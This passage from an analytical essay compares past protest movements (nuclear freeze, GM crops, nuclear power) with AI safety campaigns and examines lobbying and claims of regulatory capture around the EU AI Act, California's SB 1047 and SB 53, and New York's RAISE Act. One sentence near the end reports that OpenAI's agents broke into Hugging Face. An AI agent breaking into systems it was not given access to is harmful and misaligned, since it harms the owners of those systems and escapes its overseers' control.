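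McAdam concludes that the objective size of a threat predicts protest poorly, and that people first have to agree that it is a threat. Even a plain injustice may not be enough to make people resist. In a 1982 experiment, William Gamson and colleagues paid 33 groups of strangers to discuss a petrol station owner whose business an oil company wanted to take away. The organiser pressed them more and more openly for statements that would help the company in court. Slightly fewer than half resisted. McAdam thinks the strangers found it hard to resist partly because they had no shared identity, unlike members of a church or a union.

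### The nuclear freeze

In 1980, the American defence researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Several peace groups had been asking for a halt by the United States alone. Forsberg told them that most Americans would support a halt by both sides.

Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, reports that American support for the nuclear freeze averaged 72 percent in five polls from 1983, with 20 percent opposed. On 12 June 1982, nearly a million people demonstrated in New York, in what was then the largest political rally in the country's history. That autumn, the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine. According to the Kroc Institute (2025), more than 18 million people voted on it that year, 60 percent of them in favour, though the votes were not binding. More than 370 city councils,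 the main trade union federation and most large religious bodies also supported the campaign. In 1984, the Democratic Party put the freeze in its platform.

The freeze movement's main opponent was President Ronald Reagan, who was building up the American nuclear arsenal. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* draws on memos from Reagan's presidential library. In April 1982, one aide warned that it would be very hard to neutralise the movement completely, and proposed countering it through the media and friendly think tanks. Another wanted the administration to adopt the word "freeze" to win over some of the movement's supporters. Reagan publicly claimed that foreign agents had helped start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it.

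In May 1983, the House of Representatives passed a resolution in favour of a nuclear freeze, after amendments had weakened it. Weeks later, the House voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile. The Senate rejected the freeze. Reagan had by then announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles, which Maar argues took away much of the campaign's momentum. News coverage fell sharply after 1983, Reagan won 49 states in 1984, and the two governments never negotiated a freeze. The political scientist David Meyer argued in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) that established politicians had helped the movement grow and then weakened its demand.

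Historians disagree about whether the nuclear freeze campaign moved Reagan towards arms control. Wittner and David Cortright, a peace activist and scholar who wrote the Kroc Institute's account, think it did. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. He said both before Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader who later signed treaties with him, took power in March 1985. Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) also concluded that public pressure had helped to bring American governments to the negotiating table. Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson instead portray Reagan as having long wanted to abolish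 nuclear weapons for his own reasons.

The memos show that the White House feared the nuclear freeze movement, but it first responded by campaigning against it. The change in Reagan's language is the best-supported effect, because it followed so closely. The treaties are harder to credit to the movement, since they also needed a Soviet leader willing to make large concessions. Wittner answers that the Western peace movement also influenced Gorbachev. Gorbachev said so himself, though he had reason to flatter Western audiences.

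Narrower campaigns against particular weapons had clearer results. Cortright credits them with helping to cut the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50, and with persuading Congress to end funding for nuclear tests in 1992. Congress could do both through its control of the budget, whereas a freeze needed the agreement of the president and a foreign government.

### Genetically modified crops

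Companies began selling genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in the mid-1990s. By 2018, American farmers were growing them on more than 70 million hectares, and farmers in the European Union on about 100,000.

In the 1980s, most Europeans had not heard of genetic modification, and the activists who questioned it had little influence. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. The first shipments of American GM soybeans arrived the same year, and scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep early in 1997. The disease and the cloning made people less willing to trust experts who tampered with nature or vouched for food, though neither had anything to do with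 GM crops.

European campaigners against GM food wanted it off the shelves and new GM crops out of the fields. Their allies included consumer groups, religious groups, some farmers, and Green parties that had entered several governments. They never drew crowds as large as those of the nuclear freeze movement. Some blocked ships and destroyed trial fields, while others handed leaflets to shoppers. In *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), Rachel Schurman and William Munro stress the role of supermarkets. A few chains sold much of Europe's food, competed on reputation and gained little from GM ingredients. The British chain Iceland dropped these ingredients in 1998, and its main rivals followed within about a year.

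In June 1999, five European Union governments declared that they would block new approvals of genetically modified (GM) crops. Five were enough to do so under the EU's voting rules, and the EU approved no new GM crop until 2004.

American opponents of GM food started from a worse position. Regulators had decided in 1992 that most GM foods needed no special approval, and farmers had planted millions of hectares before many shoppers noticed. Around nine in ten Americans told pollsters they wanted labels on GM food. Vermont's labelling law took effect in July 2016, but that same month Congress overrode it with a national law that let companies put the information behind a code for shoppers to scan. The activists did better where buyers could refuse the product. In 2004, the seed company Monsanto shelved its GM wheat after American farmers worried that customers in Europe and Japan would not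 buy it.

The European campaign against genetically modified (GM) foods is evidence that public pressure can stop a profitable technology, but not that the public chooses the right technologies to oppose. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no evidence that GM foods on the market were less safe to eat than conventional ones.

### Nuclear power in different countries

Movements against nuclear power used similar arguments and tactics in many countries, which makes them better for comparing political systems. *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) compared four democracies by how easily outsiders could influence a decision and how well the government could carry it out.

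| Country | Access for outsiders | Capacity to carry out policy | What happened to nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Limited to 12 reactors after a referendum in 1980 |
| United States | Open | Weak | Long delays and many cancellations |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Long delays and a smaller programme |
| France | Closed | Strong | Built largely as planned |

Where the state was weak, opponents could obstruct a programme they could not vote down. In 1977, West German courts suspended construction at four sites. In one case, the judges asked how they could identify the public interest when politicians disagreed about it. Kitschelt notes that up to then no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a reactor's licence. The lawsuits worked mainly through delay. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, cites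 an estimate that without court-ordered delays and changes in safety requirements, German nuclear electricity would have cost 6.1 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour instead of 14.7. Protest was just as widespread in France, according to Resources for the Future's *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*. French campaigners also sued often, but they lost or had their cases dismissed because French law let judges rule on little except procedure.

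Kolb objects that scholars kept studying the same four countries, all with strong movements. He compared 18, including places where the conflict was mild, and estimated what share of each country's intended reactors had been abandoned before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Abandonment was most strongly linked to open disagreement within or between the main political parties, and had no significant link to the size of the movement. France's movement was one of the strongest but prevented almost no reactors, while moderate movements in Denmark, Ireland and Norway kept nuclear power out. Those three countries had not built any reactors, so their governments had less to lose by giving up nuclear power. The open institutions Kitschelt emphasized made a difference only among countries that had already begun building reactors.

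These are simple correlations across 18 countries, and several of the conditions tend to occur together. Protest may also have caused the divisions among politicians, in which case movements mattered more than Kolb's figures suggest. Some governments would have dropped reactors anyway, because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast.

Early public opposition to nuclear power was a poor guide to the outcome. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak compared public opinion with the share of electricity that countries planned to get from nuclear power and the share they actually got. In the table, a positive lead means more people found the risks unacceptable than found nuclear power worthwhile.

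| Country | Opponents' lead, 1978 | Opponents' lead, 1987 | Nuclear share planned in 1974 | Actual share in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 points | −3 | 68% | 70% |
| Belgium | 12 | 6 | 50% | 66% |
| West Germany | 11 | 19 | 47% | 34% |
| Netherlands | 26 | 27 | 43% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | −32 | 1 | 43% | 19% |
| Denmark | −3 | 49 | 23% | 0% |
| Italy | −24 | 46 | 43% | 0% |

In 1978, Belgians were more opposed to nuclear power than Danes or Italians, yet Belgium built more reactors than it had planned. Koopmans and Duyvendak argue that opinion followed policy, since people who could not stop the reactors came to see them as less of a problem. Italy does not fit this argument well. After Chernobyl had raised opposition, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987, and the government then closed the remaining plants.

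The Chernobyl accident alarmed all of Western Europe at once, but protest surged in West Germany, rose less in Switzerland and hardly changed in France or the Netherlands. Officials in the German town of Kehl kept children off the grass, while French authorities across the Rhine said that lettuces very similar to those in Kehl were harmless. The German movement was already campaigning against a reprocessing plant and had drawn 80,000 people to a demonstration less than a month before the accident. The Dutch movement had largely demobilised. With an election weeks away, the Dutch government also postponed its decision on new reactors, leaving protesters with little to oppose. The Dutch movement got much of what it wanted after Chernobyl, even though it would count as a failure if judged by turnout.

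### Climate change

Americans have worried about the climate for decades without forming a mass movement like the one against nuclear weapons. In May 2017, more than half thought global warming should be a high priority for the president and Congress, but only 12 percent had contacted a legislator about it in the previous year. According to Stanford News' *Stanford sociologist attempts to explain puzzling lack of grassroots climate change activism* (2017), the sociologist McAdam argued that awareness had grown at a bad time in American politics, that the organisations working on the issue were poorly suited to recruiting ordinary people, and that the problem was too shapeless to present as a clear wrong. For a movement to grow, people would have to feel personally harmed and believe that joining could make a difference, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sociology professor sheds light on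 reasons for lack of grassroots climate change* (2017).

School strikes and new youth groups spread within two years, and McAdam later wrote that climate activism was growing. The explanation may therefore have identified obstacles that delay a movement but don't prevent it. In 2022, Congress passed its largest climate law, with only Democratic votes. The law relied mainly on subsidies, and a Republican Congress ended or shortened many of them in 2025.

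### What the successes had in common

Several conditions recur in the campaigns that won, but each was also present in one that lost or fell well short.

| Condition | A success that had it | A failure that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority support | GM crops in Europe | The US nuclear freeze |
| Allies among political leaders | Nuclear power in Denmark | The US nuclear freeze |
| A technology that needs official permission | GM crops in Europe | Nuclear power in France |
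| A shocking event | GM crops after mad cow disease | Nuclear power in France after Chernobyl |
| Companies able to refuse the product | GM wheat in the United States | GM poultry feed in Britain, which supermarkets rejected and then accepted in 2013 |

The freeze suggests a more exact version of the second condition, which is that allies matter most when they hold the power a demand requires. The movement's allies controlled the House, but a freeze needed the agreement of the president and Moscow. In the GM dispute, five sympathetic governments could block approvals by themselves. Even then, a victory may not last. After its referendum, Sweden resolved to close every reactor by 2010, but it later abandoned the deadline and still has reactors running.

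Drawing a list of conditions from well-known campaigns also repeats the mistake that McAdam and Boudet tried to avoid. Social Change Lab's 2025 essay for Waging Nonviolence named five ingredients that an AI safety movement would need: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunities. Its examples were movements that had gained mass support, such as the civil rights movement and the school strikes for the climate. Those examples cannot show how often all five ingredients were present but no mass movement followed. Chernobyl, which the essay gives as a trigger event, produced a surge of protest in only one of the four countries that Koopmans and Duyvendak compared.

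### How well the cases fit AI

Some people who want to pause AI development see the European campaign against GM crops as a hopeful precedent. Small protests helped stop a technology with rich and powerful backers within a few years, even though GM crops had not caused a disaster. Public opinion changed quickly once campaigners could build on events unrelated to the crops.

The comparison between GM food and AI is weak in other ways. GM food offered European shoppers almost no benefit they could notice, whereas many people already use AI every week. A pause on more powerful models would leave existing ones available, but companies would still warn users about what they stood to lose. AI also has no close equivalent of the supermarkets, since developers sell directly to millions of people and businesses. Europe could keep GM crops out of its own fields whatever the United States planted, but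 a country that halts AI development at home is still exposed to dangerous systems built abroad.

The nuclear freeze is a closer match for campaigns that want an international treaty. Forsberg called for a mutual halt, which answered the objection that the Soviet Union would race ahead and made the idea popular. A similar demand might appeal to the many Americans who want AI to slow down but also want to stay ahead of China. But as with the freeze, no state referendum or vote in Congress could bring about a mutual halt.

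Opponents of reactors and GM crops could also win by delaying a decision, because a reactor needed a licence and a new crop in Europe needed approval. Critics of AI mostly lack this advantage. An American company needs no licence to release a new AI model, so delay in Congress favours the company. Data centres do need local permits, which puts their neighbours in a stronger position. A law that required approval before a model's release would make delay favour the critics, and this could matter more in the long run than the first safety standards written into the law. Such a law would not guarantee that critics win, however, since France also required licences for reactors and its regulators approved nearly all of them.

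## Lobbying records and the evidence for capture

The failure of bills to regulate AI doesn't establish that the industry has captured the government, though many of the bills' supporters infer that it has. Most proposals with popular support fail in the United States anyway.

### What counts as capture

In a 1971 article, the economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. He later advised researchers to infer a law's purpose from its effects, by finding out who gained and who lost. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that anyone who looks for winners will find some, because every regulation leaves somebody better off. Stigler's method can therefore make almost any law look like a product of capture.

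Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. They define capture as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

1. Say what the public interest is, in a form that others could show to be mistaken.
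2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry deliberately sought the change, and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the federal railroad commission. He wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", while the supervision was almost entirely nominal. Generations of writers have quoted this letter as proof that the railroads had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss argue that it proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected to happen.

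Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the rules or start again. Stigler worried about industries that obtain rules, but an industry can also get rules weakened or removed, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. One way is preemption, as when federal banking agencies ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks.

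People allege both kinds of capture in AI regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to regulate AI will depend on the dominant companies for expertise and end up serving them. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) goes further and argues that big business created the rules itself. Supporters of regulation mostly fear corrosive capture.

Defining the public interest is the hardest part of the test. Carpenter, writing in the online magazine ProMarket, suggests using the intent of the laws Congress has passed. Congress has passed few laws on AI, so majority opinion is often the nearest substitute. But a majority can be wrong about what would make people safer, as many Europeans probably were about genetically modified food.

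### How companies influence policy

The most detailed study of influence on American AI policy is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), for which Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in January and February of that year. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, four of them in Europe. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI at the time. The researchers showed them a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

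| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academia | Funding laboratories, professorships and conferences | 10 |
| Managing information | Withholding facts, or publicising only the flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
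| Media | Shaping news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |

Agenda-setting can be as simple as repeating that regulation would hand victory to China. It can also mean steering a discussion into engineering details, where the companies know the most. One interviewee compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

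Companies can also gain influence through jobs, since officials may go easy on a future employer, and companies hire former officials for their contacts. Two interviewees separately mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who became involved with the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption that would have helped it. Interviewees disagreed about how much such moves mattered in the United States, though several expected them to matter more once there were rules to interpret.

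Legislators have good reason to listen to AI companies, which know things about their own models that nobody else does. A former congressional staffer described a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime. They gave "genuinely helpful information", mixed with points that suited the company. Taking such advice becomes capture only if it leads to worse policy for the public.

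Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured at the time, though many worried about the industry's influence. Most feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought it made little sense to speak of regulatory barriers when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

These interviews are good evidence of how insiders think influence works, but 17 people's opinions can't show that influence changed any particular policy. The interviews also predate the industry's super PACs, so donations would probably rank higher today.

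### When few people are watching

Donations were named in only four of the 17 interviews, which is consistent with *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper. The book compares the politics of corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. It concludes that managers usually got the rules they wanted because they were better at lobbying and legislators deferred to them, and that campaign donations mattered much less. Lobbying and deference worked while voters paid no attention. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper summarizes the book as "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

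According to American Affairs, Mark Smith examined over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, took a position, and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Businesses unite mostly on big issues, which voters also notice. Like most evidence on salience, this finding is only a correlation.

Culpepper's theory suggests looking at amendments as well as votes. AB 2013, a 2024 California law, requires developers to disclose what data they trained their AI on. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) follows the bill through the legislature. After industry groups objected, legislators reduced "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and let companies give general ranges for the amount of data. They also limited the bill to generative AI, added exemptions and left out any means of enforcement. Some of these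 changes may have been sensible, since a loose definition of AI can cover ordinary software. But few voters would have heard of them, and a poll on whether companies should disclose their data would not have distinguished the original bill from the amended one.

### What the American records can prove

US law requires lobbyists to report who paid them, how much and on what subjects. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to $5.79 million, but POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods. Alternatively, the higher figure may add fees reported by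 outside lobbying firms, which a company's own total may already include, so the lower figure is safer to use.

Older technology companies spend more. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), and Meta spent the most of the large technology companies in early 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six companies in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* reports that 774 organisations, including weapons makers, banks and health companies, lobbied on AI in 2025, about five times as many as in 2020.

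The disclosures prove that companies tried to influence AI policy, which is part of the third condition for capture. They do not prove that the companies succeeded, and they rarely reveal what a company asked for. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a bill's appearance in a filing does not mean the company opposed it. Anthropic, for instance, has supported some AI safety laws. Spending may also rise because regulation has become more likely, in which case a record quarter reflects the industry's anxiety as much as its power.

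Public comments show more about what companies tell regulators. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments about AI that companies, universities, campaigners and others had sent to US federal agencies, to test the idea that industry wins by overwhelming regulators with technical evidence. Comments from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited roughly eight times as much research as businesses.

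This is a useful check on one theory of capture, although a company can supply plenty of technical information without citing anything. Companies may also divide the work with trade associations, which usually speak for them and cited more legal and government sources than individual firms did. A company that can get a private meeting also has less need to write a persuasive public comment.

### Lobbying on the EU AI Act

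The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, after three years of negotiation. In 2023, industry accounted for 77 percent of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, whose finding Wei and colleagues cite. That shows unequal access, but the companies that met the Commission may have wanted different things.

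The AI industry shaped the EU's AI Act but didn't get its most important demand. Documents obtained by Time magazine in 2023 show that OpenAI had urged officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. The final act doesn't classify them that way, but it gives their developers a separate set of duties. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for the underlying models with codes of conduct. This would have helped Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha, but the EU kept binding rules.

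In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the act's main obligations. A Commission spokesman ruled it out, but that November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months as part of a wider plan to simplify digital laws. Most of those rules had been due to take effect in August 2026.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes such simplification as the uncritical adoption of an industry demand. The sequence of events does suggest influence, and the companies' intent is on record. But the technical standards for complying were also late, and enforcing rules that nobody knows how to follow may not serve the public. European leaders were also worried about falling behind economically, and the US government was pressing them to relax their technology laws.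 The records do not show how much each of these factors contributed to the proposal.

Birhane and colleagues also searched 100 news articles for signs of capture and found 249 instances of 27 mechanisms. They say the count does not measure how far capture has occurred. Their list includes breaking or stretching existing laws, which is misconduct but doesn't require influence over the rules. They also found that companies and governments often argue that regulation stifles innovation, but this may be true of a particular rule.

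### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down, and it would have let the state attorney general sue them if a model caused or threatened serious harm (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The legislature passed the bill in August 2024 by about three to one in each house, and Newsom vetoed it a month later.

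Polls of Californians put support for SB 1047 anywhere from 28 to 77 percent. The low figure came from a poll that first told people that "burdensome regulations" could drive companies and jobs out of the state. The high one came from the *California Likely Voter Survey*, which asked about a proposal to regulate AI safety. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* is probably the most trustworthy, because the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) agreed the wording with an economist who opposed the bill. It found more than six in ten voters in favour. But when AIPI (2024) asked in July how legislators should vote, 38 percent were unsure, while 47 percent said for the bill and 15 percent said against.

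OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Several Democratic members of Congress and some prominent AI researchers also opposed it, while other researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, supported it. The AI Alliance, whose founders include Meta and IBM, argued that it would burden open-source developers and limit start-ups' access to advanced models. The objection was serious because a developer that lets anyone download a model can't control how people use it. OpenAI argued that rules on catastrophic risk should come from the federal government.

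Some opponents also misdescribed the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists false claims about which developers the bill covered, what its shutdown requirement meant and when someone could be guilty of perjury.

The Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) gave a different reason for the veto. Newsom wrote that the bill could create a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

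Newsom signed SB 53 a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. Like SB 1047, it applies only to the largest models, and it puts most of its duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, so SB 1047's narrow scope is unlikely to have been his main objection. SB 53 requires these companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It leaves out SB 1047's liability for harm, outside audits and shutdown requirement. Between the veto and the signing, Newsom asked a panel of experts for advice, and their report also emphasised transparency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

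On the strict test, the veto is a plausible but unproven case of capture. If majority opinion is the measure of the public interest, the veto moved policy away from it, and companies worked openly for that outcome. But the governor may have decided for his own reasons. He had said he wanted to keep California's lead in AI, which an elected official can want without any lobbying. If industry pressure was decisive, SB 53 makes the result look more like weak capture than strong capture, because the public still got some protection. SB 53 also fits badly with the theory that big companies want rules to hold back smaller rivals, since most of its duties do not apply to small companies.

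SB 1047 is consistent with Culpepper's argument, even though it was one of the loudest fights over AI that any legislature had seen. The attention came mainly from people who worked on AI. More than a third of voters were unsure about the bill, so the governor had little reason to expect that vetoing it would lose him votes.

### The attempt to ban state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Large technology companies and investors lobbied for the ban, and the Trump administration supported it.

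Supporters of the ban had a reasonable case. AI models are used across state lines, and a start-up might struggle to comply with 50 sets of rules written by legislatures with little technical expertise. Supporters also feared that California would in effect regulate the whole country. But Congress had no national law ready to replace the state laws, so the ban would have left many harms unregulated.

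The opposition was unusually broad. Forty state attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the ban, as did 17 Republican governors and 260 state legislators from all 50 states. Children's safety groups, unions and musicians joined them, along with Steve Bannon and other conservatives who distrusted large technology companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued against it.

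Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, whose state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, briefly agreed to a shorter ban with exceptions. She then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

The vote counts against the claim that the industry controls Congress. The companies had money, access, the president's support and a bill that could not be filibustered, and they still lost. The case fails the second condition of the strict test because the policy did not change.

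Still, the 99 to 1 vote exaggerates the opposition. With 47 senators in the Democratic caucus, four Republicans were enough to defeat the ban. Once the ban was clearly going to fail, even supporters such as Ted Cruz voted to remove it. Defeating a proposal is also easier than passing one, so the vote does not show that the same coalition could win a federal safety law.

It is unclear how much the wider public contributed. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposed the ban, found voters against the ban by about three to one. Yet when Fox News asked voters that December who should regulate AI, only 26 percent chose the states. Few Americans ranked AI among their top issues in 2025, and most had probably never heard of the provision. The governors, attorneys general and state legislators had more immediate reasons to act, since the ban threatened their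 powers. They were already organised, and their senators had to listen to them. Public concern may have mattered mostly because it made the ban hard to defend once these officials had drawn attention to it.

The industry and the White House tried again in the autumn to get a federal ban on state AI laws. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that the administration renewed its call for the ban, and that a group linked to the super PAC Leading the Future announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single national standard. Republican leaders failed to get a ban into the annual defence bill. On 11 December, President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. David Sacks, a technology investor and then the president's AI adviser, had argued for the order.

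The order is better evidence of corrosive capture than the vote, because a small group in the executive branch pursued what Congress had refused. But calling it successful capture would require showing that states weakened or dropped laws because of the order, and that those laws served the public.

In July 2026, Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, attributed the government's preference for informal signals over enforceable rules to the companies' lobbying. *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, quotes her as saying that the industry had lost resoundingly in Congress but that very little else had changed in regulation, so it had been a good quarter for the companies. The same article reports that a month earlier the government had used export controls to stop the release of Anthropic's Fable model because of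 fears about cybersecurity. That complicates her explanation, because a government that can block a leading developer's model is not simply under the industry's control, even if it prefers to deal with companies one at a time.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 by large majorities in both houses. In the Shorenstein Center's survey, New Yorkers, like residents of every other state covered, were more worried about too little AI regulation than about too much. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the bill. She signed it in December, the week after Trump's executive order, but only after legislative leaders had agreed to amend it.

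The amendments brought the act much closer to California's SB 53:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test of who is covered | Over $100 million to train a model | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million in training costs | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of disaster | Yes | No | Yes | No |
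| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | A share of the model's training cost | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The ban on release was the most important loss. The act requires a company to describe its safety measures and report incidents, but does not forbid it to release a model that it has good reason to think is dangerous. The lower fines matter too, since a million dollars is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline and gained a new state office to oversee the largest developers.

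Leading the Future opposed the bill and, while the bill awaited the governor's signature, began a multimillion-dollar campaign to defeat its lead Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, in his run for Congress. Lau and colleagues quote the group's complaint that the bill was part of a "patchwork" of state laws that would slow American progress and help China. The demand for consistency had some merit, because a company that follows one set of rules in both states can spend less on lawyers, and two large states with matching laws come close to setting a national standard. That does not explain why New York had to match the weaker law, though it would have been hard to persuade California to reopen a law it had just passed.

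This case comes closest of the three American cases to meeting the strict test. The two versions of the text show how policy moved towards what the industry wanted, and the industry's efforts are on record. The case also fits Culpepper's theory, since legislators passed the bill in public votes and the governor's office weakened it in private talks that few voters followed.

The evidence does not show whether lobbying caused the changes to the bill. New York governors often demand amendments before they sign a bill, so the bargaining was not unusual in itself, and Hochul may have wanted to match California whatever the companies said. A researcher could learn more by comparing the companies' written requests with the governor's successive drafts from those six months. If language that only the companies had proposed appeared in the drafts soon afterwards, the case for weak capture would be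 much stronger.

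## Campaigns about advanced AI and the dispute over a mass movement

The AI companies also faced much smaller organised opponents in these fights. Some of these groups collect signatures from famous people, some march, and some brief legislators one at a time. They disagree about whether AI safety, the work of preventing advanced AI from causing serious harm, should become a mass movement.

### Open letters and statements

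None of the leading AI laboratories announced a pause after the open letter of March 2023. The extinction statement two months later made no specific demand. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* (2023) reports that more than 350 people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Campaigners accused of scaremongering could then quote the industry in their defence. An American executive order on AI and Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, followed within six months. However, Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits both to people inside government and think tanks, and President Trump has since revoked the order.

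In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass people at almost all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public strongly supported it. The signers ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon. In the LabourList article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), one signer urged Britain's Labour government to outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence.

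Within a year, legislators in London and Washington had introduced bills to do that, though neither has become law. Both bills had more direct causes than the statement, though it may have made the idea more respectable. A campaign group drafted the British bill. Senator Bernie Sanders promised the American one the day after Jacob Coxon posted about leaving Anthropic, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. His co-sponsor, Representative Greg Casar, came to fear extinction by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, according to *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* by the blogger thezvi.

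By late September 2026, OpenAI had taken a step close to what the 2023 letter asked for. A spokesperson said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Coxon had resigned, and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* had reported on a new open letter calling for control over the pace of AI development. Outside experts also suspected the leading companies of wanting to look cautious before the elections and their own share sales. Any of these is a more likely cause of the pause than the 2023 letter, which was more than three years old.

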